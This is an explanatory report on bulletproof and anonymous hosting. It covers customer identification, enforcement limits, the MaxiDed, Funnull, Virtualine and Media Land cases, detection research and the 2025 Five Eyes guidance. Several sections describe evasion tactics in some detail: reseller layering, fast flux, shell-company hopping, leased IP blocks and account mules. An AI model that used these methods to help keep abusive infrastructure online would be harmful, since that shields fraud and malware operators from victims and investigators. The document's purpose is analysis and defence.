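# Bulletproof Hosting and Anonymous Cloud Computing: How Servers Are Rented Beyond the Reach of Enforcement

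## What is bulletproof hosting, and what does a host normally know about its customers?

Bulletproof hosting providers rent out servers while knowingly tolerating abuse and helping customers keep operating through complaints and takedowns. A takedown forces a server, a domain name or a whole host offline by seizure, court order or disconnection. The customers run phishing pages, control networks of hijacked computers, spread malware or trade in stolen data. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, defines a bulletproof host as one that "knowingly and intentionally markets and leases" its infrastructure to cybercriminals. The Australian Signals Directorate's *"Bulletproof" hosting providers* (2025) describes the "bulletproof" label as "pure marketing", because these services are as vulnerable to disruption as any other infrastructure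 provider.

A host can also rent out a server without learning who the renter is, even if it has no sympathy for crime. Such a host skips the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a provider verifies who a customer is and, if the customer is a company, who owns or controls it. A service that rents without verifying identity is called "KYC-free", whether or not it tolerates crime. Bulletproof hosts tend to be KYC-free, but not all KYC-free hosts are bulletproof. Press coverage sometimes treats the two as the same thing.

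### The supply chain of a rented server

Anything on the internet, whether a bakery's website or a ransomware gang's control panel, needs a computer that stays on, a building with power and cooling, an internet address, a connection to other networks and a way to pay. Most customers rent a server from a host, which has put the rest together.

A dedicated server is a whole physical machine, while a virtual server is a share of one, isolated by software so that it behaves like a separate computer. Customers rent both by the hour or the month. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of 24 hosting providers and web agencies from eleven countries, also describes shared hosting, a cheaper and simpler option in which many websites use one server's memory and bandwidth. One physical machine can run many virtual servers. When Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers from a single host in November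 2025, thousands of virtual servers went offline, according to TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting*.

Regional internet registries, such as RIPE NCC in Europe, allocate internet addresses. They also assign an identifying number (ASN) to each autonomous system (AS), a network that announces its own addresses to the rest of the internet. A host may run its own AS or use addresses that belong to its upstream provider, the company that supplies its servers or connection. Anyone can look up which AS announces a given address, so a victim can find somebody to complain to, but the lookup doesn't identify the customer using the address.

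Suppose someone rents a virtual server on a machine in the Netherlands. The data centre operator supplies floor space, power and cooling. It knows which company leases the rack but normally doesn't know what runs on the machines. The upstream provider knows the host as a business customer and can see how much traffic flows to and from which addresses, but it has no list of the host's customers. The host divides the machines into virtual servers and can record which account had which address at which moment. Investigators usually want that record most. But the account may belong to a reseller, a firm or person who rents servers from a host and rents them on to others. Then the host knows the reseller, and only the reseller can know who is using the server, though it may have chosen not to find out.

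The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's exploratory study *Verkenning aanpak bad hosting* (2025) describes customers who resell hosting to customers who resell it again. Reselling is legal, but it makes end users harder to identify, because they can easily stay anonymous or be based abroad, and resellers often ignore police demands for data or respond with encrypted files. Bulletproof hosts are resellers too. CISA finds that they increasingly resell infrastructure they have leased or stolen from legitimate companies, which may not know it. The companies involved can also have separate owners. Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (2026) describes a Dutch sanctions case of May 2026 in which one firm allegedly fronted for the host and another supplied the connection, and investigators searched two data centres.

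The best evidence of how much companies higher up the chain know about their customers is a warning that the Dutch police send to hosts every year, listing companies that present themselves as criminal service providers on forums and other platforms. According to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), a letter to parliament, hosts do not always know that they have such customers and can act as soon as the warning arrives, for instance by cancelling the contract. The minister calls the warning effective but does not say how many contracts have been cancelled. The hosts' reaction suggests that at least some of them did not know, though a host that had preferred not to know would probably react the same way once the police had named the customer in writing.

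### What an ordinary host collects

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists the information that providers typically hold about a customer, based on conversations with large and small cloud companies and on their privacy policies. This includes the customer's name, billing address, card details and contact details, along with the IP addresses from which the customer logs in, the times of access, the type of device and its language setting. Customers can falsify much of this, but not easily the billing record of which hardware they rented and for how many hours, since the provider measures that itself.

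Smaller or cheaper services may ask for far less. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (2024) examined what content-delivery networks, which keep copies of websites on servers close to their readers, require of new customers. Twenty-one required only a valid email address. Ten required a telephone number, seven a credit card and six a bank card that verifies identity, with some firms in more than one group. According to the study, only the bank card requirement makes it harder to stay anonymous. Content delivery is a different, though related, business, so the proportions may not hold for server rental, but they show that a lawful and well-known company can ask for almost nothing.

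CISA suggests that a host wanting to know more about its customers ask for proof of identity, company details and a one-cent bank payment. It also suggests having the customer send a verification code to the provider, because bulletproof hosts cycle through telephone numbers that can receive messages but not send them. A company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, is harder to establish. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, expect that customers could readily supply this information, since they already have it on hand for their banks.

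A customer's payment method can help identify them. Banks check the identity of their account holders, so a host that accepts a bank transfer benefits from that check without doing its own. The Dutch ministry's study proposes requiring the first payment to come from an ordinary bank account, so that nobody could rent a server in complete anonymity. Cryptocurrency sent from an unhosted wallet offers no such check, because the wallet is controlled only by a private key and no company has identified its holder. Virtualine, a bulletproof host whose domain the FBI seized in October 2026, had customers pay into its own unhosted bitcoin addresses under the label "NO-AML", short for no anti-money-laundering checks, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026).

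A host can see little of what a customer does with a rented machine. Heim and colleagues note that providers typically cannot inspect a customer's code or data, and that they design their systems this way. Customers can state their purpose on a form, but Egan and Heim point out that providers can hardly verify it, and that some sell "confidential" computing, which is designed to prevent them from looking. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use power consumption and the traffic between machines to recognise the training of a very large AI model (building it from data) or large-scale inference (running the finished model to get answers or actions). Their argument concerns the very largest customers, so it leaves open how much a host could infer about someone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on one or two rented machines.

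### What happens after a complaint or an order

Since hosts see so little, they mostly learn that a server is being used for harm when someone outside sends an abuse complaint. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content its customers store as long as it has no actual knowledge of it and acts promptly once it does. A complaint can create that knowledge. Dutch police and prosecutors prefer to start with such a complaint. If it has no effect, a prosecutor can in some cases, with an investigating judge's authorisation, issue a removal order.

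Under Dutch criminal law, an intermediary that obeys a removal order is safe from prosecution for its part in the offence. A malicious host could therefore ignore everyone else until the order arrives, then comply and avoid prosecution. The Dutch ministry's study explains that prosecutors who see early signs that a host is actively helping offenders may therefore skip the order, and it cites a Rotterdam judgment of February 2025. The defendant had supplied servers and addresses to a Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices that criminals used to flood websites with traffic. He had received no removal order, but the court convicted him because he clearly knew what was happening on his network.

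Unlike an order to remove content, an order for customer data can produce only what the host has. If the host collected only an email address and kept no logs of who connected and when, it can comply in full and the investigator may still learn nothing useful.

### Four kinds of provider

Hosts differ in what they ask at the door and in what they do afterwards, and the combinations give four types.

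| Provider | Asks who the customer is | Response to abuse complaints | Response to court orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary host | Usually, if only through payment details | Investigates and removes | Obeys |
| Negligent host | Barely, and seldom checks the answer | Slow or patchy | Mostly obeys, once an order arrives |
| Privacy host | No, as a matter of policy | Acts on illegal content | Obeys, but has little data to give |
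| Bulletproof host | No, or does not care whether the answer is true | Ignores them | Ignores or evades them |

Dutch officials call negligent hosting "bad hosting" and reserve "bulletproof" for hosts that knowingly help criminals. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because it depends on the host's state of mind. According to the ministry's study, a judge has to decide from the circumstances whether a very lax host is deliberately cooperating with criminals. No one seems to know how many hosts of each type there are. In 2025 the Dutch government still intended to commission research on the size of the sector and the share of bad and bulletproof hosts in it.

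Neither Dutch term covers the privacy host, although the lawful case for anonymous hosting rests on it. TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* says that bulletproof services are not all inherently illegal, and that some people need them because they live under strong censorship or want to protect their identity as a website's owner. Under CISA's definition, such a service would be bulletproof only if it also courted criminals. A government that wants to find the editor of a banned newspaper can demand or steal the host's customer file, but a host that never took the editor's name cannot reveal it. The same lack of records protects a fraudster who rents a server from that host, which is why police dislike the arrangement.

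Virtualine therefore differs from a privacy host more in its conduct than in its missing customer names. Prosecutors quote a September 2024 forum post inviting customers to use its servers for "all illegal/black hat activities", except terrorism and child abuse material. From January 2026, they say, police in Germany, Canada and Australia warned Virtualine about child abuse material on a forum it hosted, but it kept the forum online and helped the operator build a new site. In March it began selling a protection plan under which it would move a customer's server to another shell company after a police request. Virtualine disputes the allegations. The wider trade also offers ordinary services. One sanctioned chief executive sold a package that included server hosting and technical support, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *New EU sanctions crucial step in international fight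 against cybercrime* (2026).

### Three meanings of "beyond reach"

When people say that a server is beyond the reach of the law, they may mean that the host does not know who the customer is, that it refuses to act, or that it is outside the jurisdiction that wants it to act. Any one of these can be true without the others.

A Dutch prosecutor might find the same phishing page on three hosts. Host A, in Rotterdam, took only an email address and a cryptocurrency payment. It deletes the page within an hour of receiving an order, but nobody learns who put the page there. Host B, also in Rotterdam, has a copy of the customer's passport but ignores the order. Host C is on another continent. It knows its customer and obeys its own courts, but a Dutch order has no force there, so the prosecutor has to use mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state requests evidence from another.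 A rule requiring hosts to identify their customers would have solved the problem at Host A, and a raid would solve it at Host B. Host C mainly requires patience, possibly a lot of it. The Dutch ministry, which had answers from eighteen countries, reports that getting information from foreign hosts can be laborious, especially when resellers are involved.

Real cases mix the three. Press reports cited by TechRadar identify the host that Dutch police raided in November 2025 as CrazyRDP. It asked only for a username and a password, kept no logs and had a reputation as a bulletproof host, yet its servers stood in The Hague and Zoetermeer, where the police could seize them. Virtualine also promised complete anonymity, but Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline* reports that Dutch police took dozens of its servers from a data centre in Limburg, with data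 on more than 3,000 customers. It is unclear how many real names that data contains, since TechRadar's report on the case notes that such hosts rarely ask for them. Cyberbunker ran its servers from a former military bunker in Germany, also within reach of the local police.

Being abroad does little to protect a customer whose host is within the investigating country's jurisdiction. According to the IRS's *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group* (2026), in June 2026 the US Justice Department seized a cloud computing account that subsidiaries of the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, had allegedly used to launder the proceeds of fraud. Enforcement can be harder in decentralized GPU markets, where many independent owners rent out graphics processors through shared software. If such a market is permissionless (open to anyone who follows the technical protocol),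 it may have no single host on whom to serve an order.

Police may also be able to reach a company's servers but not the people who run it. The US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* gives the names, ages and home city of the people it accuses of running Media Land, a bulletproof host in St Petersburg. They are not anonymous, but they live where American police cannot arrest them. According to the indictment, which remains an allegation, some of Media Land's infrastructure is in Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, where authorities can still get at the machines with a court order or a search warrant.

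## How does a bulletproof host stay online?

A bulletproof host can lose its building, servers, IP addresses or internet connection if a supplier withdraws them, so it either owns as much as it can or makes sure it can replace each supplier quickly. Early hosts tended to own their infrastructure. *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) reports that most of the hosts now tracked by the Spamhaus Project, a nonprofit that publishes lists of abusive networks, rent theirs.

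### Hosts with their own network

The Russian Business Network, one of the pioneers of bulletproof hosting, became known worldwide in the mid-2000s. Hosts of that period ran physical servers in data centres in countries with weak cybercrime laws, according to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026). A host of this type has its own autonomous system (AS), and in the purest case it owns everything from the building to the virtual servers. Complaints about its addresses go to the host, which can ignore them. If a security company blocks one address, the host can give the customer another. Arnold describes some hosts that connect directly at major internet exchange points, where networks swap traffic, and buy connections from several large carriers, so that losing one connection does not cut them off.

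A bulletproof host also has to avoid provoking the authorities in the country where it operates. Some Russian hosts accept malicious activity as long as it does not target Russian users, according to *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting*, a study by Kropotov, McArdle and Yarochkin of the security company Trend Micro. They found no host that accepts every kind of crime, because local law and upstream providers always rule something out. Hosts that openly break the law where their servers are located are often newcomers, and police usually seize their equipment once there is enough evidence.

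Even a bulletproof host relies on other networks to connect it to the internet, though. McColo's upstream providers disconnected it because its notoriety was damaging their reputations. Media Land, the St Petersburg host whose managers American prosecutors have indicted, has the same weakness. When three governments sanctioned it in November 2025, Zach Edwards of the security company Silent Push said that it would stay online until its peering partners, the networks that exchange traffic with it, cut it off. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers* reported that one of the two partners was Russian, but the other was a British company.

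Arnold thinks owning a data centre has also become a liability, because a host cannot move one quickly. He describes a Dutch host that removed most of the malware, phishing and botnet controllers from its network after a raid in 2020. It has since hosted mostly pirated content, which attracts less attention from security researchers.

The main weakness of these hosts is that they concentrate abuse in one place. If nearly everything in a network is criminal, other networks can refuse all its traffic and lose very little. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017) reviewed systems that use this concentration to rate the reputation of a whole network, known as an autonomous system (AS). FIRE, published in 2009, combined several blacklists (lists of addresses that have been used for abuse) and looked for networks where abuse was both dense and persistent. BGP Ranking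 also scores networks from blacklists. ASwatch could flag a network before it appeared on any blacklist, because bulletproof networks change the routes they announce to the rest of the internet unusually often.

### Resellers on legitimate networks

A host can escape a bad AS reputation by spreading its customers over other companies' networks. Suppose it has 2,000 abusive addresses. In its own network of 4,000 addresses, they make up half the total. Spread evenly over twenty legitimate providers with 100,000 addresses each, they make up 0.1 per cent of each network, and blocking any of those networks would cut off many innocent customers.

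Many legitimate providers run reseller programmes, which lease out servers in bulk at a discount. Alrwais and colleagues tested two of these programmes under an invented name and address and had working servers within days. One company checked the telephone number by text message, and the other required a call that was mostly a sales pitch. Many of the cheaper providers also leave abuse complaints to their resellers, so when the reseller is a bulletproof host, complaints about its customers may end up with the host itself.

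To see how far abuse had moved, the researchers took 30,000 addresses that a commercial blacklist had listed over three days in July 2016. Only 50 of them, or 0.17 per cent, were in networks that counted as bulletproof by AS reputation. The share was low partly because a network had to score at least as badly as the average of the hundred worst to count. By contrast, about 80 per cent of the blacklisted addresses were in blocks that a provider had split off from its own allocation, and the provider's clients managed 43 per cent of those blocks. These figures show where the abuse was but don't prove who was behind it, since a blacklisted address may belong to a careless customer whose machine was hacked.

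A reseller rents its servers from another provider, which can cut it off, so Alrwais and colleagues don't consider this kind of hosting truly bulletproof. The reseller keeps its customers online by moving them. In three cases, bulletproof hosts moved servers the researchers had bought to new addresses after the old ones were blacklisted. The researchers also tracked 1.6 million domain names that moved between address blocks their system had flagged. On average, these names passed through three blocks and lasted 6.7 months.

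A more recent example is the hosting that Alexander Volosovik, the head of Media Land, also sold under the name "yalishanda". It used fast flux, in which a domain name points to a rapidly changing set of addresses. The machines at those addresses only pass traffic on, which hides the server behind them. Intel 471 counted 2,240 customer domains on 179 addresses rented from 19 hosting companies. In late April 2026 Volosovik disappeared from the forums, and a Russian court record showed that he was under house arrest in a case about payment fraud. In June, 1,439 of the domains were still active, and about 80 per cent of those still used machines that Intel 471 had linked to him. Somebody may have taken over the service, or the servers may have kept running as he left them.

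### Looking for abuse in delegated blocks

Blocking a whole AS was now too crude, and single addresses changed too fast to be worth blocking, so Alrwais and colleagues looked between the two, at the address ranges that providers hand to resellers. A provider can record such a delegation in Whois, the public directory that the regional registries keep. The researchers collected 25 Whois snapshots, taken ten days apart between December 2015 and August 2016, covering all of IPv4, the older and still dominant form of internet address. They combined these with about 1.5 terabytes of passive DNS data, a historical record of which domain names pointed to which addresses.

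The researchers computed 14 features for each delegated block. Two of them, the block's size and age, came from Whois, and a third was the reputation of the AS around it. The other eleven came from DNS and included how quickly domain names came and went, how long each address stayed in use and how much of the block was occupied. A bulletproof host tends to fill every address it has paid for and to have customers who don't stay long. It could hide these signs by leaving addresses empty or turning away its most abusive customers, but either would cost it money.

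The researchers trained a classifier on 891 address blocks that Spamhaus had tied to criminals and 818 that belonged to large hosting companies. In cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a classifier on examples held back from its training, it caught 98 per cent of the malicious blocks, and only 1.5 per cent of the blocks it flagged were clean. They ran it on all five registries' records and flagged about 39,000 blocks in 3,200 autonomous systems. Fifty of those systems accounted for more than half of the flagged blocks.

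These accuracy figures probably overstate how well the method works in practice. About half of the labelled blocks were malicious, whereas most blocks on the internet presumably are not. The classifier wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the clean blocks in the test. At that rate, each scan of 192,000 blocks would produce around 2,800 false alarms among the roughly 20,000 flagged, or about one in seven. The researchers' spot check of 20 flagged blocks found one clear false alarm, but that sample is too small to establish the true rate.

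The method did much worse on blocks that the researchers had found by buying from bulletproof hosts, detecting only a third of them. These examples were noisy, since one rented address does not make the whole block criminal, but they were the closest thing to a test on the real market. The method was also slow. Blocks that it did not flag in the first snapshot took 130 days on average to show enough activity, while the blocks that providers withdrew had lasted about 120 days. A host that moved at an ordinary pace could therefore be gone before it was flagged.

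Some providers seemed to help bulletproof hosts avoid detection by constantly assigning IP address blocks and taking them back. The detection method needs months of activity, but a block reassigned this quickly leaves few traces in passive DNS before the host moves on. The method also assumes that providers keep accurate Whois records, which a provider working with a bulletproof host might not do. At one company that moved about 7,000 blocks between its own subsidiaries, the classifier flagged 44. Alrwais and colleagues could not tell whether the company was evading detection or had innocent reasons for moving them.

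### Marketplaces for other people's servers

Some bulletproof hosts run a marketplace instead of owning or leasing servers. Kropotov and colleagues describe operators who match customers with providers whose rules and locations suit the customer's plans. The operator is useful because it knows many legal hosts and how each handles complaints, and it may also settle disputes between customers and providers. If one provider drops out, the operator can send customers to another.

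This arrangement undermines the method of Alrwais and colleagues, which looks for a block of addresses that a provider has assigned to a bulletproof reseller. A marketplace operator may never receive such a block, because third parties supply the machines from their own addresses, often alongside lawful customers. Researchers were later able to check the method against the internal records of one such marketplace, MaxiDed.

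This flexibility leaves a marketplace's operator with less control over the servers. Suppliers can switch off a server or let the police copy it, so the operator can hardly promise secrecy or uninterrupted service. Kropotov and colleagues found forum users who claimed that some hosts went out of business after the authorities seized servers the hosts had sublet from others. The operator also needs some record of who sold what to whom, which could expose both suppliers and customers if the authorities seized it.

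### Shell companies, leased addresses and borders

All three kinds of host hide behind companies. Arnold compares two bulletproof hosts that used machines in the Netherlands. One owns its network. The other, now defunct, assembled its service from other companies' parts, an approach Arnold calls "separation of liabilities".

| | Host with its own network | Host built from rented parts |
|---|---|---|
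| Building | Owns and runs a data centre | Rents space in a data centre |
| Servers | Owns nearly all of them | Owns some of them |
| Connection | Several large carriers, plus exchange points reached through decoy internet providers | Resold by the data centre operator, partly through a decoy carrier |
| Addresses | Allocated directly by RIPE and rarely changed | Leased from several brokers |
| Company | Long-running British, Dutch and Seychellois firms | A disposable American shell company with anonymous directors |

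A complaint about the second host may pass from company to company without anyone acting on it. The data centre operator refers it to the customer who rents the space, who refers it to the owner of the servers. The owner has only an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet for the person responsible, and the company that provides the connection says it only carries traffic. Each of them may be telling the truth, or the same people may own several of the companies. Spamhaus knows of cases in which one of these companies received a police request and forwarded it to the bulletproof host, giving the host time to warn customers or tamper with evidence.

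IP addresses have also become disposable, because brokers lease out blocks of IPv4 addresses and a host that loses one block can go to another broker. Some brokers don't keep the registry's records accurate, so Whois, the public directory, may show neither the real user nor the broker's involvement. This is another problem for detection methods that rely on Whois, and it weakens a proposal, under discussion among police and anti-abuse groups, to freeze or withdraw the addresses of criminal hosts. A few hosts do want to keep their addresses. In August 2025, Spamhaus saw one in the United States buy blocks that it had previously rented.

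Shell companies can also help a host appear to act on complaints. Kropotov and colleagues give the example of a host whose AS belongs to a company in the Seychelles, while its address space is with another AS in Ukraine. When complaints pile up, the owners move the addresses to a new company and close the old one. To the people who complained, it looks as if someone has acted, but the customers are still online. Virtualine sold a similar service, a protection plan that moved a customer to another shell company after a police request.

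Countries differ in what they prohibit and how fast they respond, and hosts take advantage of both. Location databases placed one forum for stolen credit cards in Belize, although Kropotov and colleagues think its server was probably in Russia. An investigator who believed the databases would start by asking the wrong country for help. Even an investigator who starts with the right country may need records from companies in several countries, and the customer can move while each request for legal assistance is processed. Offshore registration can attract suspicion, so more bulletproof hosts now use shell companies in Britain and the United States, according to Spamhaus, because a superficial customer check is less likely to question them.

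Lawful hosts that want to protect speech use some of the same arrangements. Mahjoub (2017), in *Behaviors and Patterns of Bulletproof and Anonymous Hosting Providers*, warns that bulletproof hosts and privacy hosts tend to be hard to tell apart in practice. An offshore company with anonymous owners is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of crime.

### Funnull and the American clouds

Funnull Technology, a company based in the Philippines, resold services from the largest cloud providers. Over about a month in the autumn of 2024, Silent Push counted more than 200,000 hostnames on Funnull's content-delivery network. A computer program had generated more than 95 per cent of them. Many of the sites belonged to "pig butchering" scams, in which a fraudster spends weeks winning a victim's trust and then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

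Funnull rented addresses from mainstream cloud companies and used them as the public addresses for its customers' sites. When a visitor's computer looked up the name of a scam site, it received an alias belonging to Funnull, which led to a second alias and then to a rented address. The visitor and any security software saw an address belonging to Amazon or Microsoft, which few organisations can block without serious disruption. When the cloud company closed the address, Funnull pointed the alias at a new one.

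Silent Push's *Infrastructure Laundering*, published in January 2025, put Funnull's total at more than 1,200 addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. Most lasted no more than a few weeks. In December 2024 the two companies supplied nearly 40 per cent of the addresses Funnull was using. Although both companies are American, only 20 of the 438 addresses in a snapshot covering all suppliers were in the United States. The great majority were in Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore.

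Silent Push distinguishes this "infrastructure laundering" from bulletproof hosting because Funnull expected takedowns and relied on getting new accounts faster than cloud providers could close old ones. For customers the difference is slight, since Funnull still kept them online. The cloud providers were ordinary hosts that did act, but too slowly. Silent Push saw signs that Funnull used stolen or fraudulent accounts, though it concedes that outsiders can see little of how this worked. It also asks why the providers did not watch for new addresses linked to Funnull's few aliases, which its own analysts could see. Providers told Silent Push that the complex DNS set-up had left gaps in what they could observe. In late January, Edwards told KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, that dozens of the same Amazon and Microsoft addresses were still forwarding Funnull's traffic.

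Searching for delegated blocks would probably not have helped, because the rented addresses were scattered among those of other cloud customers. Alrwais and colleagues had run into this problem years earlier. One server they bought from a bulletproof host was in a block owned by Amazon, and they could not label the whole block malicious based on one address.

On 29 May 2025 the United States sanctioned Funnull and its administrator Liu Lizhi, a Chinese national. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* reports that American victims had reported losses of more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each. The Treasury linked Funnull to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI. It also said that Funnull had bought a repository of code used by web developers and altered the code to redirect visitors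 from legitimate websites to scam and gambling sites. The sanctions freeze any property Funnull and Liu have in the United States and generally forbid Americans, including cloud companies, to do business with them. On the same day, the FBI published technical details of the network covering October 2023 to April 2025 so that companies could find and close the sites.

The network kept operating by changing its methods. Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026) describes new front companies, one of which claimed to have served 10,000 clients since 2015 although its domain dated from March 2025. The operators replaced nine stable alias domains with more than 175 random ones and began blocking visitors from the United States, which also made it harder for American investigators to view the sites. They still obtained cloud accounts through "account mules", people who open or acquire accounts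 for someone else. The network used one Amazon address for seven consecutive months in 2025. Silent Push sells tools for tracking such networks and has an interest in making them sound formidable, but the Treasury's account of the bulk purchases supports its main findings.

### What the November 2025 guidance asks of internet providers

On 19 November 2025, CISA published joint guidance meant to counter hosts that move, together with agencies from the Netherlands and the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). Silent Push and Amazon's cloud division contributed. The agencies ask internet providers and other network defenders to keep an automatically updated list of addresses and networks that they are highly confident are malicious, and to share what they find. Before filtering anything on the list, defenders should decide whether to block an entire AS, a range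 or a single address, and record the reason.

Caution is needed because bulletproof hosts often lease only a small part of an AS from a legitimate provider, so blocking the whole AS can cut off lawful websites that use the same provider. Traffic patterns can also mislead, since an ordinary content-delivery network rotates addresses in ways that resemble fast flux. The agencies therefore want providers to remove addresses from the list once a legitimate user has taken them over, and to offer a quick way for people to ask why they have been blocked. Blocking an AS may also do little to stop the host, because it can get a new AS number within two to five business days and move its addresses there.

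Specialists disagree about how broadly to block. Intel 471 advises against blocking entire hosting companies merely because criminals have used them. Arnold recommends blocking by AS as well as by address, using a Spamhaus list of criminal networks, and Spamhaus has blocked whole allocations belonging to some address brokers because abuse there was so bad. The two positions are compatible if the list contains only networks with hardly any lawful users, but such a list would not block the resellers or Funnull's cloud addresses.

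The agencies hope that filtering will push criminals towards legitimate providers who respond to complaints. Some criminals already use such providers. After Volosovik disappeared, 84 of his customers' domains moved to Cloudflare, a large content-delivery company. Whether this helps depends on how quickly such companies act, and Funnull was able to use some of its addresses for weeks or months.

The guidance also asks internet providers to verify new customers and agree on a sector-wide code of conduct. When they find an abusive AS, they might block its malicious ranges for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and then ask the company that manages the ranges, or its upstream provider, to confirm that the abusive customers have gone. If neither has acted, they would block the ranges again. The agencies suggest writing the code into peering contracts, so that a network exchanging traffic with a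 host like Media Land would have contractual grounds to disconnect it. The measures are voluntary, and a provider that earns money from such a host can decline to sign the code.

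## What does a bulletproof server cost, and who makes money from it?

Criminals can rent a bulletproof server for not much more than an ordinary one. At MaxiDed, a marketplace for bulletproof servers, the median dedicated server that allowed abuse cost $146 a month, compared with $95 for one that did not. MaxiDed made only about $280,000 in just over seven years, before paying staff. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) took these figures from MaxiDed's own databases, which police had seized. They are the best financial evidence, but they cover a single company that closed in 2018. Other evidence on prices and profits comes mostly from advertisements, leaked chats and the occasional cryptocurrency wallet.

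### MaxiDed's records

MaxiDed was legally based in Dominica, in the Caribbean. Its domain name dates from 2008, and it seems to have sold ordinary hosting at first. In 2011 it became a bulletproof host, openly advertising that customers could use its servers for certain kinds of abuse. It had no autonomous system or internet addresses of its own, so it depended on other companies for both. When police closed it in May 2018, it was offering 2,921 packages (server configurations at a monthly price) that allowed abuse. Noroozian and colleagues compared it with five other bulletproof hosts, the largest of which offered 55.

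Dutch and Thai police arrested two men, allegedly the owner and the administrator of the hosting company MaxiDed. In a notice titled *MaxiDed take down*, the Dutch National Police accuse the company of using Dutch infrastructure to rent servers to criminals, who could use them to send spam or flood websites with traffic.

Dutch investigators rebuilt MaxiDed's administrative system from the seized servers and gave the researchers access to its database and source code. The records cover January 2011 to May 2018 and include 56,113 server packages, about 67,000 orders and more than 64,000 payments. Two of the seven researchers worked for the Dutch police's high-tech crime unit. Another was Alrwais, whose method for detecting bulletproof resellers was tested against the data.

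The operators could have falsified their books, so the researchers compared the books with outside evidence. Police had been tapping the administrative server for more than two years before the takedown, and the intercepted data matched what they later seized. Every package that appeared on archived copies of MaxiDed's shop from 2015 to 2018 was also in the database. For more than 50 packages on sale in April 2018, the purchase price in the database matched the price on the upstream provider's website.

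The check on payments was weaker. Dutch police had obtained ten days of records for one account at WebMoney, an online payment service, and these matched only 17 of the 31 WebMoney payments in MaxiDed's database for that period. The other 14 may have gone through different accounts. The database also had internal errors. About 3 per cent of server orders referred to packages it did not list, and the payment records had a 135-day gap in early 2011. Most of the errors date from 2011 and 2012, when the business was small.

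Together, the checks make it unlikely that someone had invented or altered the books. They can't rule out business that the operators never entered. The seized servers held no live chats, for example, so the books could be missing deals agreed by chat and paid for elsewhere.

### Who sold what to whom

Fourteen outside merchants sold servers through MaxiDed, and MaxiDed sold some itself. The merchants listed servers from legitimate hosting companies at a higher price under MaxiDed's name, often copying the listings from the companies' public auction pages. Customers did not know that the merchants existed. Once a customer had paid, the merchant rented the server from the hosting company. MaxiDed kept 20 per cent of the sale and passed the rest to the merchant.

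The arrangement divided the risks between MaxiDed and its merchants. Merchants had to deal with the upstream providers, who might notice the abuse and end the contract, while MaxiDed had to find customers and handle their money. Merchants supplied nearly all the packages that permitted abuse, and MaxiDed itself supplied only 29.

For each package, the merchant chose which of twelve listed kinds of abuse to allow. The mildest included file sharing and adult content. Automated spamming and counterfeit pharmacies were more serious, followed by scanning the whole internet. The most serious was spoofing, which means forging the source address of traffic and helps attackers flood a victim's website. The public list left out the worst uses. In a live chat before the takedown, one of the researchers asked for a server for malware, spam and controlling a botnet. MaxiDed's staff replied that they allowed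 this but didn't mention it publicly, and sent links to suitable packages.

Support tickets show that MaxiDed's staff knew what customers were doing with their servers. One customer asked for a fresh operating system because he had run a botnet control server on the machine and expected complaints. MaxiDed reinstalled it within minutes. Another customer, who had told MaxiDed what his server was for, complained that it was down. MaxiDed asked for a $300 "abuse fee" to switch it back on, about two months' rent for a typical dedicated server.

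Of the 56,113 packages, 14,931 allowed some form of abuse. Customers bought only 3,066 of these, about a fifth, in 9,439 orders. They bought an even smaller share of the ordinary packages, about one in twenty. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that demand limits this market, since supply was plentiful. The number of unsold packages somewhat exaggerates the excess supply. Merchants rented a machine only after a customer had paid for it, so unsold packages left no servers idle. Still, merchants could clearly have supplied many more servers than customers wanted, so removing some of the supply would not have caused a shortage.

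### What customers paid

The median virtual server that allowed abuse cost $35 a month, 40 per cent more than the $25 for one that didn't. For dedicated servers the difference was 54 per cent. These medians cover all servers on offer, whether or not anyone bought them. The comparison did not match machines one by one, so some of the difference may come from better hardware.

Prices varied more with the kind of abuse. The researchers sorted the packages into five groups by the riskiest activity each allowed. The first five columns of the table come from their data. The last is a rough estimate of the rent customers lost to early shutdowns, calculated as the share of leases that ended early times the median number of days lost, divided by the length of the lease.

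| Riskiest use allowed | Median monthly price | Median lease | Leases ended early | Median days lost | Rent lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 | 2% |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated or adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 | 5% |
| Chained VPNs, dedicated file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 | 7% |
| Gambling, spam tools, counterfeit pharmacies, ignored copyright notices | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 | 4% |
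| Internet-wide scanning | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 | 1% |
| Spoofing | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 | 4% |

A package that allowed spoofing cost 3.5 times as much as one that allowed no abuse. The prices for each group appear to combine virtual and dedicated servers, so the type of server may explain part of the difference.

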